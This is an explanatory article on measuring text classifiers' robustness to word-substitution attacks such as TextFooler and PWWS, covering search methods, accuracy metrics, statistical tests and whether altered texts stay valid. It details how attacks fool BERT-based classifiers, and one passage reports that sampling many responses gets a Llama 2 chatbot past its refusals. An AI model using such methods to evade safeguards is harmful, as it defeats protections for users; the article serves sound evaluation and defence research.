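# Testing the robustness of text classifiers with greedy, beam and particle swarm search

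## Word-substitution attacks and what a robustness claim means

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news stories into reliable and false. Researchers call a classifier robust if small changes that preserve a text's meaning do not change its label. They usually test this with an adversarial attack, an automated search for such a change that does alter the label. The classifier under attack, including any defence built into or around it, is called the victim model.

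*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software library for such tests, gives an example. A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labels the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive, with a probability of 99%. TextFooler, an attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless". The classifier then labels the review negative, with a probability that rounds to 100%, although no human reader would take the new version for a complaint.

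If a search finds even one permitted change to a review that flips the label, the classifier is not robust on that review. Developers of defences want to establish that no permitted change flips the label, and a search is poorly suited to establishing that.

### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues divide every attack into four parts. The goal function defines what counts as success. For a classifier, success usually means any wrong label (an untargeted attack), but it can also mean one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The transformation defines the allowed changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two letters. Constraints rule out changes that go too far, such as those that turn a noun into a verb. The search method determines which of the remaining texts to try, and in what order.

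In the film review, the goal was to make the classifier give any label other than positive. TextFooler's transformation replaces a word with one of its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that words with similar meanings lie close together. Its constraints require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and the new sentence to have a minimum similarity to the old one. Its search method ranks the words by importance and replaces them in that order.

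Substitutes can also come from other sources, including thesaurus-like databases and language models that predict a missing word. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) surveys the options. Each source has its own weakness. For example, ordinary word vectors place "fast" near "slow" because the two occur in similar contexts. Many attacks therefore use vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart.

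The transformation and the constraints together determine the search space, which is the set of altered texts the attacker may use for a given input. The search method does not affect what this set contains. This matters when reading published results because a named attack combines all four parts. *S-GBT* (2026), a recent defence paper, tests its method against a genetic attack, an attack called PWWS and particle swarm search. According to the table of attacks in *TextAttack*, the genetic attack takes its substitutes from adjusted word vectors, PWWS from the WordNet database and particle swarm search from the HowNet database. In their original form, the three therefore differ in vocabulary as well as in search method. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) criticise this kind of comparison in *Searching for a Search Method*. If a new attack succeeds more often than an old one, the cause may be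 a better search or looser constraints, and only a comparison with the search space held constant can separate the two.

Most of this work assumes a black-box setting. The attacker can send any text to the victim model and receives a label and the probability of each class, but has no access to the model's architecture, weights or training data. One call to the model is a query. From the probabilities the attacker computes a score for each altered text, usually

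score = 1 − (probability that the victim model gives to the correct class).

"Perfect performance by the actor" starts with a score of 0.01, and replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" raises it to almost 1. With two classes, the label flips once the score passes 0.5. The search tries to raise the score. If it used only the label, it couldn't distinguish a substitution that moves the model halfway to a mistake from one that does nothing.

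### Why nobody can try every text

The obvious way to test robustness is to try the whole search space. Suppose a text has W words and each word has T permitted substitutes. Every position then offers T + 1 choices, since the original word may also stay, and the choices are independent of one another. That makes (T + 1)^W combinations. One of them is the original text, which leaves

(T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts.

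For the five-word film review, with five substitutes per word, this comes to 6^5 − 1 = 7,775, and a computer can check them all in seconds. Jin and colleagues put the average length in a standard collection of one-sentence film reviews at 20 words. With W = 20 and T = 5 the count is

6^20 − 1 = 3,656,158,440,062,975,

or about 3.7 quadrillion. At a thousand queries a second, one review would take roughly 116,000 years.

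Real search spaces are often smaller than the formula suggests, because constraints remove some substitutes and most attacks leave function words such as "the" alone. If only ten of the twenty words may change, 60,466,175 texts remain, and the same computer needs about 17 hours, which is feasible for one review but not for a thousand. However, five substitutes per word is a low limit. TextFooler starts with up to 50 per word before it filters them. Longer texts have far too many versions to check. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10^31 and a maximum of 10^271 permitted versions per review in the IMDB collection, where reviews run to a couple of hundred words.

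Exhaustive checks work when the rules tightly limit the allowed changes. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allow at most three typing errors in a seven-word sentence, each a slip to a neighbouring key. This yields 2,951 variants. The cap on the number of changes keeps the total down, and attacks on whole reviews seldom have such a strict cap.

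Attackers try a sample of the possible combinations of word substitutions, using the classifier's score to guide the search. This method is very good at finding mistakes. Against BERT on the one-sentence reviews, TextFooler cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% with an average of only 166 queries per review. But that many queries cover only a small part of the space, so for the reviews BERT still classified correctly, we don't know whether an untested combination would have fooled it.

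### Why a failed search proves little

Jia and colleagues call a victim model truly robust on a review if it correctly classifies both the review and every text in the review's search space. An attack tries some of those texts. If the model mislabels any of them, it is not truly robust on that review. If it mislabels none, either the space contains no adversarial text or it contains one that the search did not reach.

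It follows that a review on which the model is truly robust survives every attack, since there is nothing to find. Some other reviews survive as well, because the search missed. The survivors therefore include all the truly robust cases and possibly more. Dividing both counts by the same number of test inputs gives

after-attack accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy,

where after-attack accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the attack fails to break. The two are equal only if the attack finds an adversarial text wherever one exists. A better search can lower the first figure but never the second, which belongs to the model and the search space alone.

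The inequality holds only if the attack stays inside the search space. An attack that breaks the constraints can push the measured figure below the true one. Yoo and colleagues found that the original programs for genetic and particle swarm search had a step that mixed two altered texts without checking the result against the constraints, and they added the check. If a defence draws random numbers at each query, a single wrong answer may be bad luck, so the evaluator must first decide what counts as a correct classification. The inequality also applies only to the inputs in the test, and it carries over to other texts only as far as the sample represents them.

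Some methods compute certified accuracy, a lower bound on the model's true accuracy under attack. Jia and colleagues compute, for each word, a box in vector space that contains all its permitted substitutes, and then work out the widest range of values that each later stage of the network could produce from those boxes. If even the worst end of the final range gives the correct label, no permitted substitution can change it. The boxes also contain points that correspond to no word, so the calculation sometimes fails to certify a review on which the model is robust. The true figure therefore lies between certified accuracy and after-attack accuracy. Such proofs work best on networks trained specifically for them, which is why most defence papers report only after-attack accuracy, the upper bound.

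A weak search makes a defence look better than it is. Yoo and colleagues ran ten variants of search on the same BERT model, Yelp restaurant and business reviews, and search space. Greedy search that ranked words by the effect of deleting them changed the model's classification of 33.7% of the reviews it attacked. Particle swarm search changed 47.2%, which is a minimum because another search might find attacks it missed. An evaluator who ran only the greedy search would report that two thirds of the reviews had withstood attack, when at least 13.5 percentage points of that were due to the weak search.

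Work on image classifiers shows how much a weak attack can overstate robustness. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, re-tested a defence that had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation and reduced its accuracy to 0%. They call the gap between a model's true risk and the risk measured with a given attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. An obscure model makes mistakes that the attack has trouble finding. Obscurity varies between defences, so an attack that is adequate for one may be misleading for another. Comparing two defences by after-attack accuracy therefore gives the more obscure one an advantage unrelated to robustness.

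### The main families of defence

Several kinds of defence change how the classifier learns. Adversarial training adds altered texts or altered word vectors, with their correct labels, to the training data. Synonym-region training prepares the model for the whole region of vector space that a word's synonyms span, including the points between them. Regularisation adds a penalty or a limit to the training objective so that the model relies less on fragile cues.

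Other defences run when the classifier receives a text. Randomised smoothing, which *SAFER* (2020) applies to synonyms, averages the model's outputs over many copies of the text with randomly substituted words. Input purification rewrites the text before classification to try to remove the attacker's substitutions. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) makes several rewrites and averages the results. Detection methods check for signs of tampering and reject or repair suspicious texts.

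These types of defence overlap. For example, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, treat synonym-region methods as a form of adversarial training. The important distinction for testing is where each defence intervenes, because that determines what the attacker's queries return. A purifier may undo a substitution before the classifier receives it. Smoothing can make the score for the same text vary between queries. A detector adds refusal as a possible answer, which the usual score does not account for.

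### Several searches, and an attack fitted to the defence

Evaluators can bring measured robustness down towards its true value by running several search methods and by adapting the attack to the defence. These two approaches address different problems, though papers tend to conflate them.

Running several search methods helps when the score is informative but the search uses it poorly. Two substitutions may flip a label together even though neither has much effect alone, and a search that chooses one word at a time can easily miss the pair. Another search may find that pair but miss other successful substitutions. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide written mainly for image classifiers, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that no attack is strongest against every model and that running several nearly identical attacks adds little. The searches need to differ in how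 they explore the possible substitutions, and the evaluator should count an input as broken if any of them breaks it.

Adapting the attack helps when the score it follows no longer leads towards mistakes. Raina and colleagues showed how this can happen, using a model trained in the ordinary way on film reviews. A classifier computes a raw number for each class and then converts these numbers into probabilities. The researchers divided all the model's raw numbers by the same small constant, which pushed the probability of the winning class to almost 100% without changing the order of the classes. Every text kept its predicted label, so clean accuracy stayed at 89% and true robust accuracy cannot have changed either. Yet accuracy under TextFooler rose from about 18% to about 54%. With the winning probability nearly always close to 100%, the score hardly changed when a word was replaced, so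 it could no longer guide the search.

Running more searches would not have solved this problem. Raina and colleagues ran four attacks, and all four did worse against the overconfident version. None reduced the model's accuracy below 37.7%, more than double the accuracy of the untouched model under TextFooler alone. Combining the four input by input would lower that figure somewhat, but all of them depended on the same flattened probabilities. The solution was to rescale the probabilities before searching, which requires the attacker to understand how they were changed.

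An attack can be adaptive in this sense and still be black-box, because an attacker may know that a system purifies its inputs, and roughly how, without having its weights. Carlini and colleagues go further and consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's design will stay secret. Running a stock attack afresh on the defended model does not count as adaptation, although it is better than reusing texts that fooled an undefended model.

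Even a perfectly chosen score is of limited use if the search stops too early. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recommend first choosing an objective whose high values indicate a successful attack, then trying different methods of optimising it. They note that even a perfect optimiser may fail if the objective is wrong. They examined thirteen published defences, most of them for image classifiers. Almost all had already faced attacks that their developers described as adaptive, but Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of every one below the level claimed.

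## Calculating clean accuracy, after-attack accuracy and attack success rate

An evaluator needs three counts to measure robustness: the number of test inputs (N), the number that the victim model classifies correctly before any attack (C), and the number of those that the attack breaks (B). The attack skips inputs that the model already gets wrong, since there is nothing left to break. The measures are then

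clean accuracy = C / N

attack success rate = B / C

after-attack accuracy = (C − B) / N.

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page of the software library's documentation, gives an example. DeepWordBug, an attack that makes typing errors, ran against a film-review classifier on 200 reviews. The classifier got 157 of them right before the attack. The attack succeeded on 128 of those and failed on the other 29. Clean accuracy is therefore 157/200 = 78.5%, attack success rate is 128/157 = 81.5%, and after-attack accuracy is 29/200 = 14.5%.

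The three measures are tied together. Multiplying and dividing the last one by C gives

(C − B) / N = (C / N) × (C − B) / C = (C / N) × (1 − B / C),

or, in words,

after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Anyone who has two of the figures can calculate the third, which makes the identity a quick check on a published table.

### Checking a published row

In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended BERT with TextFooler on the whole test set of SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They report 92.09% clean accuracy, 93.14% attack success and 6.32% after-attack accuracy. These figures are consistent, because multiplying clean accuracy by one minus the attack success rate gives 0.9209 × (1 − 0.9314) = 0.0632.

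Their table also has a column for "performance drop rate", the accuracy lost under attack divided by clean accuracy. For this row it would be (92.09 − 6.32) / 92.09 = 93.14%, the same as the attack success rate. The column shows the average over three attacks, 81.73%, which is exactly the mean of the three success rates and so isn't additional evidence.

The identity can fail when the counts come from different sets of inputs. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured clean accuracy on full test sets but ran their attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. For undefended BERT on AG News, a collection of news stories, they report a clean accuracy of 94.5% and a TextFooler success rate of 79.6%. The identity gives an after-attack accuracy of 19.3%, while they report 19.1%, a difference that could easily come from random sampling.

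Dividing after-attack accuracy by (1 − attack success rate) helps investigate larger gaps, because it recovers the clean accuracy of the attacked inputs. RanMASK, a defence that classifies many randomly masked copies of a text and combines the results, has 92.3% clean accuracy on the IMDB film reviews in the same benchmark. TextFooler's success rate against it is 74.6%, which implies 23.4% accuracy after attack, but the reported figure is 22.0%. Division puts clean accuracy on the attacked inputs at 86.6%, and the results for two other attacks give 86.5% each. Accuracy on a random sample of 1,000 would rarely differ from 92.3% by more than 1.7 points, and undefended BERT shows no such gap.

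*GenFighter* (Islam, Serra and Jajodia, 2024) also combines full-set clean accuracy with a 1,000-input attack, and RanMASK again stands out. On IMDB under PWWS, RanMASK's clean accuracy and attack success rate imply an after-attack accuracy of 50.8%, but the paper reports 46.9%. Sampling is unlikely to explain the gap in either case. The defence may have run with different settings in the two measurements, such as fewer masked copies during the attack. An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring clean accuracy on the same inputs and with the same defence settings as in the attack, and reporting full-set clean accuracy separately.

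### When the two robustness measures disagree

After-attack accuracy and attack success rate can put the same two defences in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues tested ALS, a training method that adapts label smoothing (training towards targets a little short of 100%), and another defence called AdvFooler. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, PWWS produced these results:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | After-attack accuracy |
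|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 85.65% | 75.25% | 21.20% |
| AdvFooler | 83.28% | 74.94% | 20.87% |

ALS classifies more reviews correctly under attack than AdvFooler, but the attack also succeeds against it more often. Per 10,000 reviews, ALS starts with 8,565 correct answers and keeps 2,120, while AdvFooler starts with 8,328 and keeps 2,087. After-attack accuracy and attack success rate rank two defences differently when one defence's proportional lead in clean accuracy is larger than its proportional deficit in the share of correct answers it keeps. Here ALS's lead is 2.8% and its deficit is 1.2%.

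After-attack accuracy is the share of all incoming texts that a system would classify correctly if someone attacked every one of them. It is the more useful figure for choosing a system to deploy. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attacker can overturn. It is suited to comparing attacks on one model or studying how fragile a model's correct answers are.

After-attack accuracy and attack success rate can both mislead without clean accuracy. For example, a program that labels every film review positive is useless as a classifier, but no attack can change its answers, so its attack success rate is 0%. On a set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its accuracy is 50% both before and after an attack, and this after-attack accuracy is higher than that of either defence in the table.

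Real attackers seldom touch every input, and an operator can allow for this. If attackers alter a share q of the texts, expected accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × after-attack accuracy.

On SST-2 under TextFooler, ALS has 91.32% clean and 18.07% after-attack accuracy, against 92.09% and 6.32% for undefended BERT. ALS is therefore 0.77 points less accurate on ordinary text and 11.75 points more accurate under attack. If all mistakes are equally serious, ALS is the better choice once attackers alter more than about 6% of the texts. Carlini and colleagues likewise note that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are improbable and mistakes on attacked inputs do little harm.

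### Different denominators for attack success rate

Papers don't agree on what to divide by. The 200 reviews in TextAttack's example yield three quite different "success rates" from a single run:

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broken inputs, out of those first classified correctly | 128 / 157 | 81.5% |
| Broken inputs, out of all test inputs | 128 / 200 | 64.0% |
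| Inputs wrong at the end, including the 43 wrong from the start | 171 / 200 | 85.5% |

Most of the work cited here uses the first definition. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) defines the rate over all test examples when describing its method, but its experiments count only correctly classified ones, to keep clean accuracy from confounding the result. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through audio, makes the same restriction so that the model's ordinary errors don't inflate the rate. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also makes this restriction, but calculates after-attack accuracy over all inputs.

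If initial errors count as successes, the attack success rate includes mistakes the attack didn't cause. *SoK* (2024), which proposes a framework for studying what attackers know, warns that this inflates the rate for attacks on models that already perform badly. It suggests a score that compares the attack with unaltered inputs and is negative if the attack does worse than those inputs.

Li and colleagues and Islam and colleagues both divide successes by the number of texts "attempted", but it is unclear whether this includes texts the model got wrong before the attack. For undefended BERT on AG News, dividing by all inputs would give a success rate of about 75.4% (94.5% clean accuracy minus 19.1% after-attack accuracy). Li and colleagues report 79.6%, which fits only if the initial errors are left out.

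*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) calculates attack success rate by dividing by all the adversarial examples that the attack generates. If an attack produces several altered texts per input, this is a rate per text, which can't be converted to a rate per input without the underlying counts. Papers also differ in what they count in the numerator. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, found that some papers require success within a fixed number of queries and others do not.

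### Averaging the number of queries

Many papers also report how many queries the attack made, on the reasoning that a more robust model takes more effort to break. Li and colleagues average the attacker's queries in general, while Islam and colleagues average them per attack. Wang and colleagues count the queries needed "to achieve success", which suggests that they leave out failed attacks. TextAttack's example reports an average of 32.7 queries for "157 successful attacks", but only 128 of the 157 succeeded, so it is unclear which attacks the average covers.

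Including failed attacks in the average query count can reverse the conclusion about a defence. Suppose an attack breaks 100 inputs, 50 of them in 20 queries each and 50 in 100 queries each, for an average of 60. A defence then protects the 50 harder inputs, and the attack stops after 200 queries on each. The average over successful attacks falls from 60 queries to 20, as if the model had become easier to break, while the average over all attacks rises to 110. However, the average over all attacks depends heavily on when failed attacks stop, which the evaluator decides. The most informative report gives the average for successes, the average for failures and the number of each.

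Even a well-defined query average may be a poor measure of robustness. Islam and colleagues ran PWWS on IMDB against an undefended RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and against their own defence, which paraphrases unusual texts before classifying them. With the defence, after-attack accuracy rose from 14.4% to 64.8%, but the average number of queries rose by only 5%, from 1,529 to 1,606. PWWS orders its replacements by how much each would change the model's probability, so it makes most of its queries before the first replacement. The query count then depends mainly on the length of the text and the number of synonyms. In Wang and colleagues' results, the two measures sometimes move in opposite directions. Under PWWS on SST-2, a synonym-region defence called DNE has higher after-attack accuracy than undefended BERT (19.67% against 13.78%) but takes fewer queries (105 against 128).

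### Scoring a defence that can reject an input

When a defence includes a detector, the right way to count refusals differs for unaltered and altered texts.

Refusing to classify a text is an error when the text is unaltered. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, considers a website that sends flagged posts to human moderators, so every false alarm adds to their workload. By Rusert's figures, three detectors guarding a BERT classifier wrongly flagged 15.5%, 26.7% and 33.5% of unaltered Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Clean accuracy should therefore count a text as correct only if the system both accepts it and labels it correctly, and the share of refusals should be reported alongside.

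The right rule for scoring altered text depends on what the attacker wants. A spammer needs the message to get through with the wrong label, so a refusal defeats the attack. This calls for a lenient rule, which counts an input as broken only if the attack finds an altered text that the system accepts and mislabels. For an attacker who wants to stop other people's posts from appearing, a refusal is enough, so the appropriate rule is a strict one that also counts any refusal of an altered text as a break.

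In an example with 1,000 inputs, the classifier alone labels 920 correctly. The detector refuses 80 of those 920, so clean accuracy is 84.0%. An attack gets wrong labels accepted on 500 of the remaining 840 inputs, can only force a refusal on 100, and achieves neither on 240.

| Rule | Broken | Attack success rate | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: accepted with a wrong label | 500 | 59.5% | 34.0% |
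| Strict: wrong label or refusal | 600 | 71.4% | 24.0% |

The identity holds in both rows because each row uses a single rule throughout. The search must also optimize for the outcome that the rule counts as a success. An attack built to find accepted mistakes will avoid refusals, so its log will contain fewer refusals than an attacker could force.

Evaluators should not drop refused texts and report accuracy on the rest, because a system could then reach 100% by answering only the easiest inputs. Detectors usually have a threshold for how suspicious a text must look before the system refuses it, and results at one threshold reveal little about results at others. Carlini and colleagues suggest a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how the share of attacks caught and the share of ordinary inputs wrongly refused change with the threshold. Evaluators need to rerun the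 attack at each threshold on the curve, since the threshold affects which altered texts get through.

### Sampling error

A test on 1,000 inputs estimates how the model would do on all texts of that kind, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different result. If after-attack accuracy is p, measured on n randomly chosen inputs, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 20% after-attack accuracy, this is ±2.5 percentage points for 1,000 inputs and ±3.5 points for 500. Halving the interval takes four times as many inputs. Attack success rate has a wider interval because its denominator is smaller. In the 200-review example, the interval is ±4.9 points for after-attack accuracy and ±6.1 points for attack success rate, which is calculated from 157 reviews.

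The formula is unreliable close to 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 1,000 inputs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, though the model might still withstand the attack on a few texts in a larger sample. A common rule of thumb sets the upper limit for the share of texts that withstand the attack at 3/n, or 0.3% here.

A narrow confidence interval doesn't show that the search was effective, because a weak search run on a million inputs gives a very precise overestimate of robustness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for attacks on chatbots in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explaining that confidence intervals and significance tests account for sampling variation but not systematic mismeasurement.

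### Comparing two defences on the same inputs

Suppose a classifier labels 230 of 1,000 inputs correctly under attack with defence A and 200 with defence B. If the defences were tested on separate random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 3 percentage points would run from −0.6 to 6.6, so B might be the better defence. But evaluators normally attack both on the same inputs. Some texts are easy to break and others are hard, whatever the defence, and a paired test accounts for this shared difficulty by comparing the two results on each input.

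McNemar's test, the usual choice, looks only at the inputs on which the defences differ. Call b the number that survive under A alone and c the number that survive under B alone. If the defences are equally robust, each such input is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. With reasonably large counts, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With small counts, the evaluator can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

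The totals of 230 and 200 are compatible with very different evidence:

| Survive under both | Under A only (b) | Under B only (c) | z | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 50 | 20 | 3.6 | 1.4 to 4.6 points |
| 80 | 150 | 120 | 1.8 | −0.2 to 6.2 points |

The first row is strong evidence for A and the second is inconclusive. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two accuracies alone, which is a good reason to publish the outcome for every input.

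ALS and AdvFooler differ by 0.33 points in after-attack accuracy, which on a thousand reviews is a net difference of three or four. Even if the two differed on only four reviews and ALS classified all four correctly, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight. Their order on either measure is therefore no reason to prefer one to the other.

Comparing attack success rates takes more care, because each defence's rate covers only the inputs it classified correctly before the attack, and the two defences get different inputs right. One option is to keep only the inputs that both classify correctly before the attack. Another is the bootstrap, which draws inputs at random with replacement, keeps both defences' results for each input together, and recalculates the two rates. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference between the rates varies.

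### Reporting a randomised search over several seeds

Particle swarm search makes random choices, so two runs on the same input can end differently. The seed is the number that fixes those choices. An evaluator who runs the search with several seeds can average after-attack accuracy over the runs, or count an input as broken if any run breaks it, which is a form of the per-input worst case.

Averaging after-attack accuracy over seeds can give a very different result from counting an input as broken if any seed breaks it. For example, a victim model might classify 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly before the attack. Suppose the search always breaks 500 of these, never breaks 200, and breaks each of the other 200 in half of its runs. A single run then leaves 300 correct on average, for an after-attack accuracy of 30%. Over five seeds, only about 6 of the 200 uncertain inputs survive every run,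 so the any-seed accuracy is 20.6%. The average describes what one run of the search typically achieves, while the any-seed figure is closer to true robust accuracy, provided the victim model is not random.

Attack success rates are not directly comparable when they allow different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate used the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second used a single response. If one response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time. In their own experiment, they sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a version of the Llama 2 chatbot. Sampling 50 responses to each request at a high randomness setting gave a success rate of 83%.

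A sound report therefore uses the same number of seeds for every defence and gives that number, the mean and spread of after-attack accuracy over the runs, and the any-seed figure. Presenting the most successful run as typical is misleading.

The spread between seeds cannot replace the sampling interval. In the example above, runs would typically differ from their mean by about 0.7 points, while the choice of inputs adds about 2.5 points of uncertainty either way. Five runs on the same 1,000 inputs still test only 1,000 inputs, and treating them as 5,000 makes the interval far too narrow. Because five runs use up to five times as many queries as one, the any-seed result should appear with the total number of queries per input, especially when compared with a greedy search that ran only once.

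## Deciding which altered texts count as valid attacks

After-attack accuracy counts an input as broken whenever the attack finds a text in the search space that the classifier mislabels. This assumes the original label is still right for every text in that space. If a substitution turns praise into criticism, the classifier is correct to change its answer, yet the attack counts as a success. An overly strict rule on substitutions causes the opposite problem by excluding harmless rewordings that might have fooled the classifier.

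### Sources of substitute words

Attacks usually take substitutes from word vectors, WordNet, HowNet or a masked language model. Most vector-based attacks use counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to keep antonyms apart. They compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which should be near 1 for synonyms and near 0 for antonyms. Words with different meanings can still end up close together if people use them in similar ways. For example, A2T, an attack based on these vectors, changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news story (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*).

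WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. An attack that doesn't identify which sense the text uses can pick a synonym for the wrong sense. HowNet describes words by sememes, which are basic units of meaning, and an attack can swap words whose sememes match.

A masked language model such as BERT suggests words that fit the sentence but may differ in meaning from the original. For example, "good" and "terrible" fit equally well after "The acting was". In Singh and colleagues' examples, BAE, an attack that takes its substitutes from BERT, replaced "powerful" with "short" and "tears" with "greed".

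### Constraints on the altered text

Besides checking the part of speech, an attack can require the altered text to stay similar to the original. It can set a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of each original word and its replacement. It can also use a sentence encoder to turn each text into a single vector and require the two vectors to be close enough. Some attacks also cap the share of words they may change.

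These limits vary enormously. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran four attacks on the same BERT classifier and 1,000 news stories from AG News:

| Attack | Substitutes | Similarity and length limits | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors | Word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.878 | 84.99% |
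| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None | 64.95% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 suggestions from BERT | Sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | 79.43% |
| BAE | 50 suggestions from BERT | Sentence similarity at least 0.936 | 14.27% |

BERT-Attack and BAE use the same kind of substitutes, but BERT-Attack succeeds more than five times as often. They differ mainly in how similar an altered sentence must be to the original.

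The way a program applies a similarity limit can matter as much as the limit itself. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version rather than the original, so small differences can add up. Its similarity threshold of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees. Two such steps in the same direction would reduce the similarity to the original to 0.54, and three would reduce it to 0.07, even though each step passes the check. When Hauser and colleagues compared each version with the original at the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. Removing the sentence similarity limit altogether gave a success rate of 88.79% on AG News, only slightly above the initial 84.99%, so the original check had hardly constrained the attack.

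### A substitution that passes the checks and changes the meaning

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a study by several of TextAttack's developers, includes a review that calls a film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". BERT labelled it negative. The TextFooler attack changed "hardly" to "just", which satisfied its limits on word and sentence similarity, and BERT labelled the new version positive with a probability of 99.8%. But "hardly memorable" means the film is easy to forget, while "just memorable" means it is memorable, if only barely. "Positive" is at least a defensible label for the new text, yet the attack still counts it as a mistake.

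They also give a clearer example, in which TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then labelled the review negative, as most readers would.

### Human evaluations

These attacks did well with human readers in their developers' own tests. Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would give. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the genetic attack, reports that human evaluators classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

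Morris and colleagues got worse results when they asked raters directly about meaning. For each combination of attack method and dataset, they collected ten ratings of each of 100 successful attacks. Raters saw the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues considered an average of 4 ("agree") the minimum for a valid attack, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. They argue that asking whether two texts are "similar" inflates the ratings, because texts that share most of their words look similar even when their meanings differ.

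Hauser and colleagues had people rate single substitutions on a scale of 1 to 7. For each attack, raters judged 100 word pairs on their own and another 100 within a short extract of the text. PWWS averaged 3.83 for the words alone but only 2.70 in context, which suggests that WordNet often supplied a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. TextFooler did best in context, yet only 24% of its substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 3% for BAE.

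An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every substitution is valid. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

valid share ≈ Σ p(i) × v^i,

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and v is the share of substitutions that score above 5. With v at 24%, an attack that changes two words has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. Over the actual numbers of changes, this comes to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues therefore say that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

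That range is an extrapolation, not a count of invalid texts, and the formula behind it treats substitutions as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this overestimates the share of valid attacks, since people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. However, good substitutions may cluster in the same texts, which would make the estimate too low. Even in the extreme case, where each text has only good or only bad substitutions, only about 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid.

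Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly opposite result in *TextShield*, a paper on a defence. They checked a sample of 200 altered sentences themselves and found that the correct label had stayed the same for 93.0% of TextFooler's, 95.0% of PWWS's, and 94.3% and 96.4% of those from two genetic attacks. They don't report how many people rated each sentence. The basis of the percentages is also unclear, because 94.3% and 96.4% of 200 are not whole numbers.

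Much of the disagreement comes from whether the question is about a text's meaning or its label, because an attack can change one and keep the other. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting altered texts, includes a news story about an email scam in which an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". The new phrase is nonsense, but a reader would probably still file the story under science and technology, its original label. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label for a classifier that separates modern from early modern English.

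For counting classification errors, the more relevant test is whether an altered text keeps its original label, but attacks may not pass even this test. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) combined human judgements with automatic measures and found that most attacks produced texts that were often unnatural and did not properly preserve the original label.

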